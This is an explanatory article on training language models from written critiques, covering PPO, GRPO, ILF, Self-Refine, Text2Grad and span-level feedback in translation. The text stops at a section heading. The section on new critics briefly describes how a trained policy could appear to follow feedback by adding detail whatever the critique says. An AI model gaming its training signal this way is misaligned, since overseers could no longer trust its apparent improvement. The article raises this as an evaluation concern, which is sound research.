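# Training language models to use natural-language critiques, and whether the skill transfers to new critics

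## What critiques, rewards and revisions are

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then adjust it to make its answers more useful. Much of this later stage, called post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure returns a number, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People who correct one another's work usually write down what is wrong and how to fix it, rather than giving a score. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for ways to train language models on such written criticism, either in place of the score or alongside it.

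*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model condenses a woman's Reddit post into one sentence about whether she should find out if her "committed" boyfriend lied about visiting an old flame. Suppose a scoring model gives this summary 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score shows only that the summary is poor. In their critique, the researchers recommended removing "committed", because the post does not stress it, and adding that the suspected visit came about four months into the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it when both of them were drunk, and that he had lied before.

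Given the post, the summary and the critique, the model wrote a new version that dropped "committed", placed the visit early in the relationship and mentioned both the denial and the earlier lies. Asked to improve the summary without a critique, it kept "committed" and added only that the woman was torn. The one-sentence summary is the first answer, the number is a scalar reward, and the new version is a revision. The critic is whoever or whatever writes the critique. (Reinforcement learning also uses "critic" for a network that predicts rewards; here that network is always the value function.)

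### How a scalar reward trains a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model, viewed as a distribution over answers, a policy. The scalar reward $R(x, y)$ is a single number that scores the whole answer.

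Training should raise the reward the policy can expect. But the reward comes from outside the model, often from a person or a program, so nobody can differentiate it with respect to the model's weights. Policy-gradient methods differentiate something else, the log-probability of what the policy actually wrote. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimator:

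$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled tokens, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $a_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before that token. The gradient term is the direction that moves the weights to make the token more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the answer or token did than some baseline, and it sets the sign and size of the update. With a baseline of 0.5, an update on the summary that scored 0.3 makes that summary less likely, whereas without a baseline it would make the summary more likely, though by less than for one that scored 0.9.

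Large updates of this kind can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, limits them. It compares the probability of each token under the new policy with its probability under the policy that sampled the answer, as a ratio $r_t$, and maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

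The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ again means an average over the sampled tokens. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token with a positive advantage more probable stops increasing the objective once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

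PPO takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. For language models this is expensive, since the second network is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

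$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four summaries receive rewards of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. The exact values depend on the formula for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the policy loss used with this estimator, points out. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would change +1.63 to +1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because each answer is scored only relative to the others in its group. The original GRPO experiments used 64 samples per prompt.

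Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves than to those it solves about half the time. If one answer in eight is correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of +2.65; if four in eight are correct, each correct one gets +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias, along with another that comes from dividing each answer's loss by its length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that a wrong answer can receive a smaller penalty per token by being longer. Dr. GRPO, the corrected version, uses only the reward minus the group mean as the advantage and fixes the length averaging.

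Two limits of the scalar reward remain after every such repair. First, all tokens of an answer share one advantage in GRPO's standard form, so an update on the 0.3 summary penalizes the accurate mention of the old flame as much as the word "committed". *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewards for single reasoning steps, and later methods attach them to marked spans. Second, when every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail eight times in a row about two times in three. A critique of any of those failures could still contain the missing step.

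### Two objectives

Work on critiques pursues two goals, and papers often run them together. One is a better first answer, from a policy that will have no critique when people use it. The other is a better revision, from a policy that will have one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, write the two as separate objectives. For the first answer alone, with prompts $x_0$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, the quantity to maximise is the single-turn expected reward:

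$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0)}\left[R(x_0, y)\right]$$

For a conversation, the policy writes $y_0$, the critic returns a critique $c_0$, and the two join the prompt to form a longer prompt $x_1$, from which the policy writes the revision $y_1$. This can go on for $H$ turns. The multi-turn expected reward adds up the scores:

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} R(x_0, y_h)\right]$$

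Every score measures how well a response answers the original prompt, $x_0$, so a revision gets no reward merely for following the critique.

Song and colleagues found that multi-turn training improved the revision but did little for the first answer, even though the first answer's reward is one of the terms in the sum. They also point out that $J_{\text{multi}}$ remains well defined if meaningless tokens replace the critiques. A policy can score well on it by treating the second turn as another try. A rising multi-turn score is therefore weak evidence of feedback-following, the ability to turn a critique into a better revision. A test of first answers would not detect a decline in this ability, because a policy might write better first answers after training and still have become worse at using critiques.

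Which objective matters depends on the use. A programming assistant can run its code and read the error messages as it works, so it benefits from better revisions. A chatbot user mostly wants a good first answer.

### Who writes the critique

Most of these methods try to capture human judgement, which is slow to collect. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed paid annotators at three tasks. On average, choosing the better of two summaries took 61.5 seconds, writing a critique took 182.5 seconds and writing an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds. Song and colleagues describe critiques as cheaper than complete demonstrations. For these texts of a sentence or two, writing a critique took about 7 per cent less time than writing the summary, though the saving should be larger where a full solution runs to pages.

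Programs cost far less. A compiler, or a set of unit tests that run the code on known cases, produces a generally reliable written description of a failure. The policy may still read an accurate error trace and attribute the failure to the wrong cause. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) name this as the main weakness of such critics in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from written feedback. Such programs also exist only where someone can check an answer mechanically.

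Another language model can criticise almost anything, and a 2022 study of self-critiquing models found that models could write useful critiques. The arrangement that needs the fewest resources uses the policy as its own critic. But, as Tayal and colleagues observe, a critic that shares the policy's blind spots will miss the errors they cause.

### Self-Refine and Imitation learning from Language Feedback

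*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses self-criticism without any training. One model answers a prompt, then criticises and revises its answer for up to four rounds. Examples in the prompt steer the critiques toward naming a specific phrase and how to change it. Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), the average gain was about 20 percentage points, but gains varied widely. GPT-4's score on dialogue responses, a measure of judges' preferences, rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its accuracy in mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. In 94 per cent of cases, ChatGPT's critique of a mathematical solution was that everything looked good, so there was seldom anything to revise. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

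How much the content of the critiques mattered depended on the task. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, Madaan and colleagues recorded a score of 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. When it was to make code faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so the model achieved most of its score without any critique. Because the model's weights never change, the effect of a critique does not carry over to the next conversation.

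Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which Scheurer and colleagues developed in papers from 2022 and 2023, trains the effect of human critiques into a model's weights. A model receives the prompt, a first answer and a human critique, and writes several revisions. A scoring rule picks the revision that best incorporates the critique. The researchers then fine-tune a model to produce that revision from the prompt alone, so ILF serves the single-turn objective of answering well without a critique.

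The 2022 experiment used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 100 critiques written by two of the authors. Smaller models could hardly use critiques. On a toy task of deleting specified words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and the next size down 8.7 per cent. After fine-tuning on the chosen revisions, the large model's summaries beat the Reddit users' own summaries in 51.0 per cent of comparisons, against 44.0 per cent after fine-tuning on first answers. Both figures have a margin of error of 5 points, and one author judged the comparisons.

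The 2023 study is much stronger evidence. It used 5,000 critiques from hired annotators, 698 test posts, independent judges and better human summaries for comparison. ILF beat those summaries in 31.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 28.9 per cent for fine-tuning on human-written summaries and 27.3 per cent for fine-tuning on first answers, each give or take 1.7 points. The critiques helped modestly, but ILF's lead over fine-tuning on human-written summaries is small enough to be noise.

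A second round of judging in the same study compared critiques with scalar rewards. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on the annotators' pairwise choices, drew 64 summaries per post from a model that had not been trained on critiques, and kept the one with the highest score. This method won 45.1 per cent of comparisons, against 36.0 per cent for ILF in that round, but it needed 64 samples for every summary. Drawing the 64 samples from the ILF model instead won 50.8 per cent. Rewards and critiques evidently carried partly different information, which is the main reason to train on both.

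It is less clear how much of the gain came from the critiques' content. Judges preferred revisions to first answers 63.9 per cent of the time when the model had a critique, and 59.4 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for a better answer without giving it a critique.

### New critics

The two ILF studies got different results from the same method of choosing among revisions. In 2022 the researchers compared numerical representations of the meaning of each revision and the critique, and kept the revision closest to the critique. In 2023 this rule did no better than chance, and its choice beat a random one 48.3 per cent of the time. The prompts and other details had also changed, but Scheurer and colleagues attribute the failure to the critics. In 2022 the researchers wrote the critiques themselves and often described the improved summary, so a good revision resembled its critique.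 The 2023 critiques came from 31 annotators, who wrote in many different ways.

The failure was in a selection rule, and a trained policy might adapt better, though it might also pick up habits of its own. In 2023, 77 per cent of the annotators' critiques concerned missing content. Choosing the longest revision won 65.0 per cent of comparisons with a random choice, while the researchers' model-based selector won 56.0 per cent. A policy trained to revise from critiques like these could do well by adding detail whatever the critique said, and it would appear to follow feedback until a critic wanted something cut. Tayal and colleagues also worry that training on critiques may teach a model to follow them indiscriminately, including the ones that are wrong. Checking for either problem requires testing the policy with a held-out critic, one that supplied no feedback during training.

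## Feedback on marked passages of an answer

Most critiques concern part of an answer. The objection to "committed" covered one word of the Reddit summary, whereas the score of 0.3 applied to the whole sentence. A critic can show where each comment applies by marking the relevant passages, or spans. Researchers have turned marked spans into rewards for individual tokens and have also given them to a model as instructions for a revision.

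### From a critique to token rewards

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) converts a written critique into a reward for each token of an answer.

GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, first judges a sample of answers. It reasons through an answer's strengths and weaknesses, writes a one-paragraph critique, and copies out the phrases it can label good or poor based on the critique. For summaries, it may pick at most two phrases of each kind. For programs, it also sees the test results and any error output. In one example, GPT-4o criticized a summary for leaving out a writer's fear of having a manuscript rejected. It labelled "200 page unpublished novel" as good, and "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor.

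Wang and colleagues then train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do the same job. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, this reward model has to write a sequence $z$, which consists of the critique followed by the labelled spans. Its loss is the ordinary one for predicting text:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\phi(z \mid x, y)\right]$$

During reinforcement learning, the 8B model replaces GPT-4o and judges each new answer the policy writes. GPT-4o's labels for all three datasets in the paper cost about $73.

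A program finds the quoted phrases in the answer and works out which of the policy's tokens they cover. Each token $t$ then receives a reward:

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } t \text{ lies in a good span} \\ -1 & \text{if } t \text{ lies in a poor span} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the summaries, about 30 per cent of tokens get a reward other than zero. From these rewards Wang and colleagues define what they call the natural language gradient:

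$$\nabla_{\text{NL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Despite the name, nothing here differentiates the critique. The formula is the usual policy gradient with the critic's marks in place of the advantages. Taken literally, it would make every praised token more likely and every faulted token less likely, and would not push the others either way. But the algorithm that Wang and colleagues actually run is PPO, and PPO's advantages also depend on what comes later in the answer. They use a standard formula called generalized advantage estimation:

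$$e_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, e_{t+l}$$

The reward $r_t$ is $\delta_t$ plus a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting model. The value function $V$ predicts the reward still to come, so $e_t$ measures how much better or worse the result at token $t$ was than predicted. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, and $\lambda$ shrinks the influence of later prediction errors.

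### A worked example

Suppose a critic praises tokens 3 and 4 of a ten-token answer and faults tokens 7, 8 and 9. To isolate the effect of the rewards, we assume the value function predicts zero everywhere, leave out the KL penalty, and set $\gamma\lambda$ to 0.95. Each token's advantage is then its own reward plus 0.95 times the next token's advantage. Working backward, token 9 has an advantage of −1, token 8 has −1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −1.95, and token 7 has −1 + 0.95 × (−1.95) ≈ −2.85. The last column gives the advantages when the last token instead receives the total reward of −1.

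| Token | Reward | Advantage with token rewards | Advantage with −1 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.66 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.37 | −0.70 |
| 4 | +1 | −1.45 | −0.74 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.57 | −0.77 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.71 | −0.81 |
| 7 | −1 | −2.85 | −0.86 |
| 8 | −1 | −1.95 | −0.90 |
| 9 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Token rewards concentrate the penalty around the faulted passage and spare token 10, which the single reward penalizes most. But token 4 has an advantage of −1.45 even though the critic praised it, because most of the penalty for tokens 7 to 9 is also counted against it. The update would therefore make a good phrase less likely. Tokens 5 and 6, which the critic didn't comment on, have advantages almost as low as token 7's.

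The value function is meant to prevent this. Suppose half of the policy's answers to this prompt contain the faulted passage, regardless of token 4, and the value function has learned to predict −1.5 just before token 7. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the prediction error at token 7 is −1.5 in answers that make the mistake and +1.5 in answers that avoid it. These errors add −1.29 and +1.29 to token 4's advantage. If the value function predicted no reward for token 4 itself, the token's advantage is −0.29 in the bad answers and +2.29 in the good ones. Over many answers it averages +1, which is what the critic awarded. If token 4 did make the later mistake more likely, the prediction would drop as soon as the policy wrote it, which would correctly lower the token's advantage.

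*TPPO* (2026), a paper on value functions in PPO, derives the general rule that a change in predicted value $\ell$ tokens ahead enters a token's advantage with weight $\lambda^\ell$. Accurate value predictions therefore matter even when the rewards are local. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, PPO trains the value function alongside the policy, with its own loss. The value predictions can be poor early in training, and the advantages may then look more like those in the table.

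### Are token rewards three times as effective?

Wang and colleagues say that token-level feedback is "nearly 3× more effective for early credit assignment" than a reward at the end. They derive this from the advantage formula, which gives a reward at token $k$ the weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}$ in the advantage of token $t$. The same reward at the last token $T$ has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$. For a fault 20 tokens before the end, the ratio of the first weight to the second is $(\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)} = 0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$.

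The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on $\lambda$. Developers who train language models on human preferences normally set $\gamma$ to 1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If $\lambda$ is also 1, the ratio is 1 and the advantage disappears. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the ratio is 1.22. Wang and colleagues call 0.95 typical, but they don't list a value for either parameter in their training settings.

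Other work on long answers favours values of $\lambda$ much closer to 1. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) shows that with $\lambda$ below 1 a final reward fades quickly as it passes back to earlier tokens, and recommends 1 for training the value function. *Le Critique* (2026) reports better results with 0.999888 than with 1 on a set of reasoning tasks, and at that value the ratio over 20 tokens is 1.002. At 0.95, the same formula gives a factor of more than a million for the first token of an average UltraFeedback answer, which is 276 tokens long. That factor measures how faint a final reward becomes at an unsuitable setting, not how much training would improve.

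The derivation also holds the value function constant, which leaves out the part of PPO that can locate a mistake when the reward comes late. A good value function lowers its prediction as soon as the faulty passage appears, so the prediction error occurs at the right token, long before the final reward. The result also does not hold when a critic mixes praise and blame. In the worked example, the first three tokens have advantages closer to zero with token rewards than with a single reward at the end (−0.34 against −0.63 for token 1), because the praise comes earlier and offsets part of the blame.

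What Wang and colleagues measured is more modest. On summaries, Text2Grad converged 22 per cent faster than PPO with a scalar reward.

### How accurate the marks are

The reward model is meant to reproduce GPT-4o's spans, and Wang and colleagues measure token by token how well it does so. Precision is the share of the reward model's marked tokens that GPT-4o marked the same way, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's marked tokens that the reward model finds. They used three datasets: SLF5K, the Reddit posts and critiques from the 2023 study of Imitation learning from Language Feedback; KodCode, programming problems with tests; and UltraFeedback, general questions and requests.

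| Dataset | Praised tokens: precision | Praised tokens: recall | Faulted tokens: precision | Faulted tokens: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLF5K | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| KodCode | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The model does best at finding faults in code, where GPT-4o had test results to work from. On UltraFeedback, it misses nearly four fifths of the tokens that GPT-4o marked as faulty, and more than half of the tokens it marks are ones GPT-4o did not mark. This low precision is a concern if, as Wang and colleagues argue, precision matters more than recall. They reason that a missed token only makes the update sparser, while a reward with the wrong sign corrupts it.

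The reward model's annotations scored higher with human annotators, who looked at 100 samples per dataset and accepted 94 per cent of the annotations on code, 86 per cent on summaries and 82 per cent on UltraFeedback. The two measurements are compatible because GPT-4o picks only the most important phrases, so a reasonable choice of a different phrase counts as an error in the comparison with GPT-4o. A person shown one span is also unlikely to notice the ones that are missing.

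### Results and ablations

The policies were Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues compared Text2Grad with PPO on a scalar reward, with ILF, and with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely than under the starting model. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary. The code column gives the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across four versions of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model to judge answers to general requests.

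| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (% solved) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| PPO, scalar reward | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, no reasoning before marking | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad comes first in every column. It also led on the other two tests of the UltraFeedback policy, scoring 84.4 against PPO's 82.7 on science questions and 7.58 against 7.43 on multi-turn conversations. The margins are moderate, and the results tables give no margins of error. The paper's text overstates some of the gains. It reports a ROUGE-L gain over PPO of 6.7 points, but the table shows 2.9 (6.7 is the gain over DPO). It also reports a gain of 3.6 points on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, but the table shows 61.6 against 61.0, a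 difference of one problem out of 164. Most of the improvement in code came from MBPP. With another model, Mistral 7B, Text2Grad again beat PPO on all three kinds of task, though on summaries only by 0.240 to 0.230.

The ablations suggest that the gains depend on choosing the right passages, not just on having more rewards. When Wang and colleagues labelled tokens one at a time, about 70 per cent of them received a mark, many of them function words, and ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, the policy's starting score. They also tried spreading the reward unevenly within each span. Giving full weight only to nouns and verbs yielded 0.237, and giving the most weight to the first tokens yielded 0.253. Both scores are below that of ordinary PPO, so a seemingly minor change in how the reward was spread within a span eliminated the method's advantage.

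A different ablation removed the reasoning and explanation that GPT-4o wrote before marking spans. Code performance dropped by 6.9 points, to below both PPO and the model before any reinforcement learning. Because the policy receives only the span labels in either case, the drop suggests that a critic marks better spans when it first explains what is wrong. When a model compared the two sets of spans for code, it preferred those chosen after reasoning in 72 per cent of cases and the others in 21 per cent. This reading fits better than Wang and colleagues' broader conclusion that the language itself is essential and that span labels alone are not enough.

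In an appendix, Wang and colleagues train with human feedback on the summaries instead of GPT-4o's, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. ROUGE-L was 0.286 with human feedback, 0.291 with GPT-4o's feedback, and 0.262 for PPO. So the method does not depend on feedback from GPT-4o, at least for short summaries. The experiment does not test whether a policy trained with one critic can use critiques from another.

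*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) also compares local and global rewards. It takes error spans from xCOMET, an automatic judge of translations, and uses them as token rewards. In one setting, the resulting policy scored 77.70 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, against 76.76 for a policy trained with one reward per sentence. Results in another setting were mixed. Token rewards scored slightly higher on BLEURT (79.10 against 78.73) and on most other measures, but much lower on chrF (61.17 against 67.88), which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one.

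### Numbers again

Text2Grad converts a paragraph of criticism into a mark of 1, 0 or −1 for each token. Researchers who want models to learn from language object to this kind of conversion. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that an explanation is already a form of supervision, and that training should use it in the update without first compressing it into a number. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods on a spectrum of compression, from those that keep the whole critique to those that keep one scalar. Token marks fall between these ends because they record where the critic found something good or bad, but not why or what to do about it.

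The paper's examples show the information lost when a critique is reduced to a reward. In one, a program had to decide whether two strings of parentheses could be joined, in either order, to form a balanced string. The reward model's critique identified the two combinations that the code failed to check, which is nearly the solution. The policy received only a reward of −1 on the faulty loop, the same reward it would have received if the critique had recommended deleting the loop. It still had to find the missing check by sampling.

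Omissions are harder still, since missing text has no tokens to mark. The summary of the novelist's post left out the fear of rejection, and GPT-4o could only fault two phrases the summary did contain. Its instructions allow it to mark material that is "less important and replaceable with more critical content", but the mark does not identify that content. This limitation is especially serious for SLF5K, because most of its human critiques concerned something missing.

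Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not differentiate through text. They argue that language determines which tokens an update affects and in which direction, which is much more than a scalar reward can convey. Token rewards also have a lasting effect, unlike critiques that appear only in a prompt, and they fit into PPO with little extra machinery, adding 9 to 11 per cent to the time of each training step. These are good practical arguments. The results support the claim that tying feedback to specific locations in an answer helps, but they do not show that this is the best use of a critique.

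*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a "feedback-conditional policy", which takes the text of the feedback as part of its input. In Text2Grad, by contrast, the policy never receives the critique. The reward model generates it, a program extracts the spans, and the policy learns from the resulting numbers to give a better first answer from the prompt alone. This training does not directly teach the policy to follow feedback. It might improve that skill by making the policy more capable in general, or weaken it through disuse, but Wang and colleagues did not test revisions after training.

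### Marked spans as instructions to revise

A critic's marks can also guide a rewrite, with whoever repairs the passage able to see the critic's reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers about a source document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. For each highlight, the annotators ticked reasons from a list ("it's too wordy", "it misrepresents what the source actually says") and could add their own. Each answer had an average of 4.7 disliked spans and half a liked one.

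Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then received each one with all the highlights and reasons. It had to repair the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. The original answer is $a^0$, the version after the first repair is $a^1$, and the final version is $a^*$. Consecutive versions $(a^i, a^{i+1})$ form a preference pair in which the later one is preferred. CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much the text had changed and discarded sequences that altered several passages at once. They obtained 1,303 pairs from 277 answers and used them to train the model to favour the improved versions.

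Human judges then compared the trained models on 40 new prompts, and CH-Wang and colleagues converted the 263 comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 |
| Final versions only, by imitation | 1377 |
| Ordinary preferences between two answers | 1465 |
| Original and first repair | 1525 |
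| Original and final version | 1612 |
| Neighbouring steps, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Neighbouring steps, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The stepwise method's 169-point Elo lead over ordinary preferences corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of comparisons. The 95 per cent interval for that lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points, but an automatic judge with many more comparisons found an even larger lead. The intermediate steps contributed little, since training on just the original and final versions did nearly as well, and the difference is well within the noise. Imitating the final versions did not improve the model, but training on the contrast between the original and final versions helped a great deal.

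Marking passages took little extra time. Annotators needed 455 seconds to fully highlight a pair of answers and judge which was better, and 419 seconds to give the preference alone. Much of the work in both cases is reading two long answers closely. CH-Wang and colleagues count 10.4 preference pairs from the longer procedure instead of one, although they warn that the pairs may not be equally useful.

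None of the seven models was trained on rewrites that Llama had made without the annotators' marks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of asking for a second draft. DPO also sometimes failed completely on pairs that differ by one phrase, though a variant designed for closely matched pairs worked better. An intermediate version may be worse than the one before it if a repaired paragraph no longer fits with the rest.

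The annotators seldom marked the same spans. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many things a reader might reasonably comment on, and treat the variation as information about the breadth of human preferences. A model trained on one person's highlights therefore learns from only a sample of what other readers would mark. As in Text2Grad, the trained model answers from the prompt alone. The rewriting step relies on Llama's existing ability to follow feedback, and the model gets no practice at this during training.

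### Earlier work in translation

Translators were marking error spans long before anyone used such annotations to train language models. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a machine translation and record its type and severity. Experiments by several groups using these annotations help separate the effect of knowing where an error is from the effect of trying again.

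Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*, trained a model to list the location, type and severity of errors, and gave the list to PaLM 2, a Google language model, as instructions for a revision, without changing PaLM 2's weights. They compared these instructions with a bare request to improve the text, a numerical score, and a statement that the text contained errors. On Chinese-to-English translations in which the error model had found a fault, quality (higher is better) rose from 66.1 to 67.7 with the bare request and to 68.8 with the marked errors, so more than half of the gain required no feedback. For English to German, the bare request added 0.1 points and the marked errors added 1.6. For long answers to questions, the bare request raised ROUGE-L by 1.6 and the marked errors raised it by 8.5.

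Over the whole English-to-German test set, including translations without detected errors, the bare request lowered quality from 83.1 to 78.9. It had not lowered quality on the faulty translations, so the damage must have come from rewriting good ones. *LLMRefine* avoids some of this damage by leaving a translation unchanged when the error model finds nothing, which accounts for part of its benefit. In human comparisons on the flagged German translations, evaluators preferred its revisions to those from the bare request 39 per cent of the time and preferred the bare request's 16 per cent of the time.

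For German, 28 per cent of the characters the error model marked lay in spans that human annotators had marked, and it found 21 per cent of the characters they had marked. Revision can tolerate imprecise marks better than one might expect, perhaps because the revising model can check the marks against the surrounding text. Xu and colleagues also repeated the cycle for up to ten rounds. They occasionally accepted a revision that scored worse, with a probability that fell over time, so that the search would not get stuck on an early version. This worked better than accepting only improvements.

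Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained a translation model on MQM annotations directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, Training with Annotations, treats a translation in three parts. Text before the first error is a good example, and the model learns to imitate it. For an error span with severity weight $w$, the loss is

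$$-|w| \log\left(1 - p_{\text{span}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability of the whole span, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model can lower this product by making any token in the span less likely, so it learns which ones to avoid. If a translator wrongly writes "disguise" and the model splits the word into "dis" and "guise", the sensible change is to avoid "dis", because "guise" is the natural continuation once "dis" is there. Text2Grad would give both pieces −1. Correct text after the first error contributes nothing to the loss, on the grounds that it follows a mistake the trained model should no longer make.

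On English to German translation, the starting model had an error score of 4.20 (lower is better). Training it to imitate every translation lowered the score to 3.57, and the new method lowered it to 2.94. DPO, which used the same annotations only to rank whole translations, reached 3.79. This is good evidence that marking where the errors are helps more than ranking alone. Of Zhang and colleagues' changes to plain imitation, ignoring the text after the first error helped most, lowering the score from 3.33 to 2.94. On Chinese to English, that change made no difference, and the new method matched DPO on the error score but beat it on another measure.

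Zhang and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning partly because every new translation would need to be marked. They tried Gemini 1.5 Pro as an annotator, but only 14 per cent of the characters it marked had also been marked by professional translators. Text2Grad reports better figures, but it compares its reward model with GPT-4o rather than with people who marked the text independently, so the figures may make automatic marking look easier than it is.

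Ki and Carpuat (2024), in *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, come closest to testing how well models follow feedback. They asked Llama 2 models to improve a translation, giving them no feedback, a score, or marked errors. The marks came from human MQM annotators, xCOMET, or InstructScore, a language model trained to describe translation errors. With prompting alone, the marks helped hardly more than a plain request for a better translation.

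After training, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to use the marks, which it had largely ignored before. Ki and Carpuat fine-tuned it to produce corrected translations, once with the human marks in its input and once with only the plain request. On COMET, a learned measure of quality, the version with marks scored 0.76 against 0.72 for Chinese to English, 0.79 against 0.74 for English to German, and 0.80 against 0.74 for English to Russian. The trained models often rewrote more than the marked error. Human judges mostly welcomed the more natural wording, although some complained of lost nuance in the Russian translations. In a separate test without fine-tuning, Llama 2 slightly worsened error-free translations when asked to edit them, and the harm was smallest when the prompt used the format for marked errors.

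The critics in this study disagreed widely about where the errors were. In a sample of 200 Chinese-to-English translations, xCOMET's error spans matched the human ones in 24 cases and InstructScore's in 25, while the two automatic critics matched each other in 51. Ki and Carpuat fine-tuned and tested their models with human marks and left automatic feedback to later work. It is therefore still unknown whether a model that has learned to act on a translator's marks can also act on xCOMET's.

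## Reinforcement learning on answers revised after a critique

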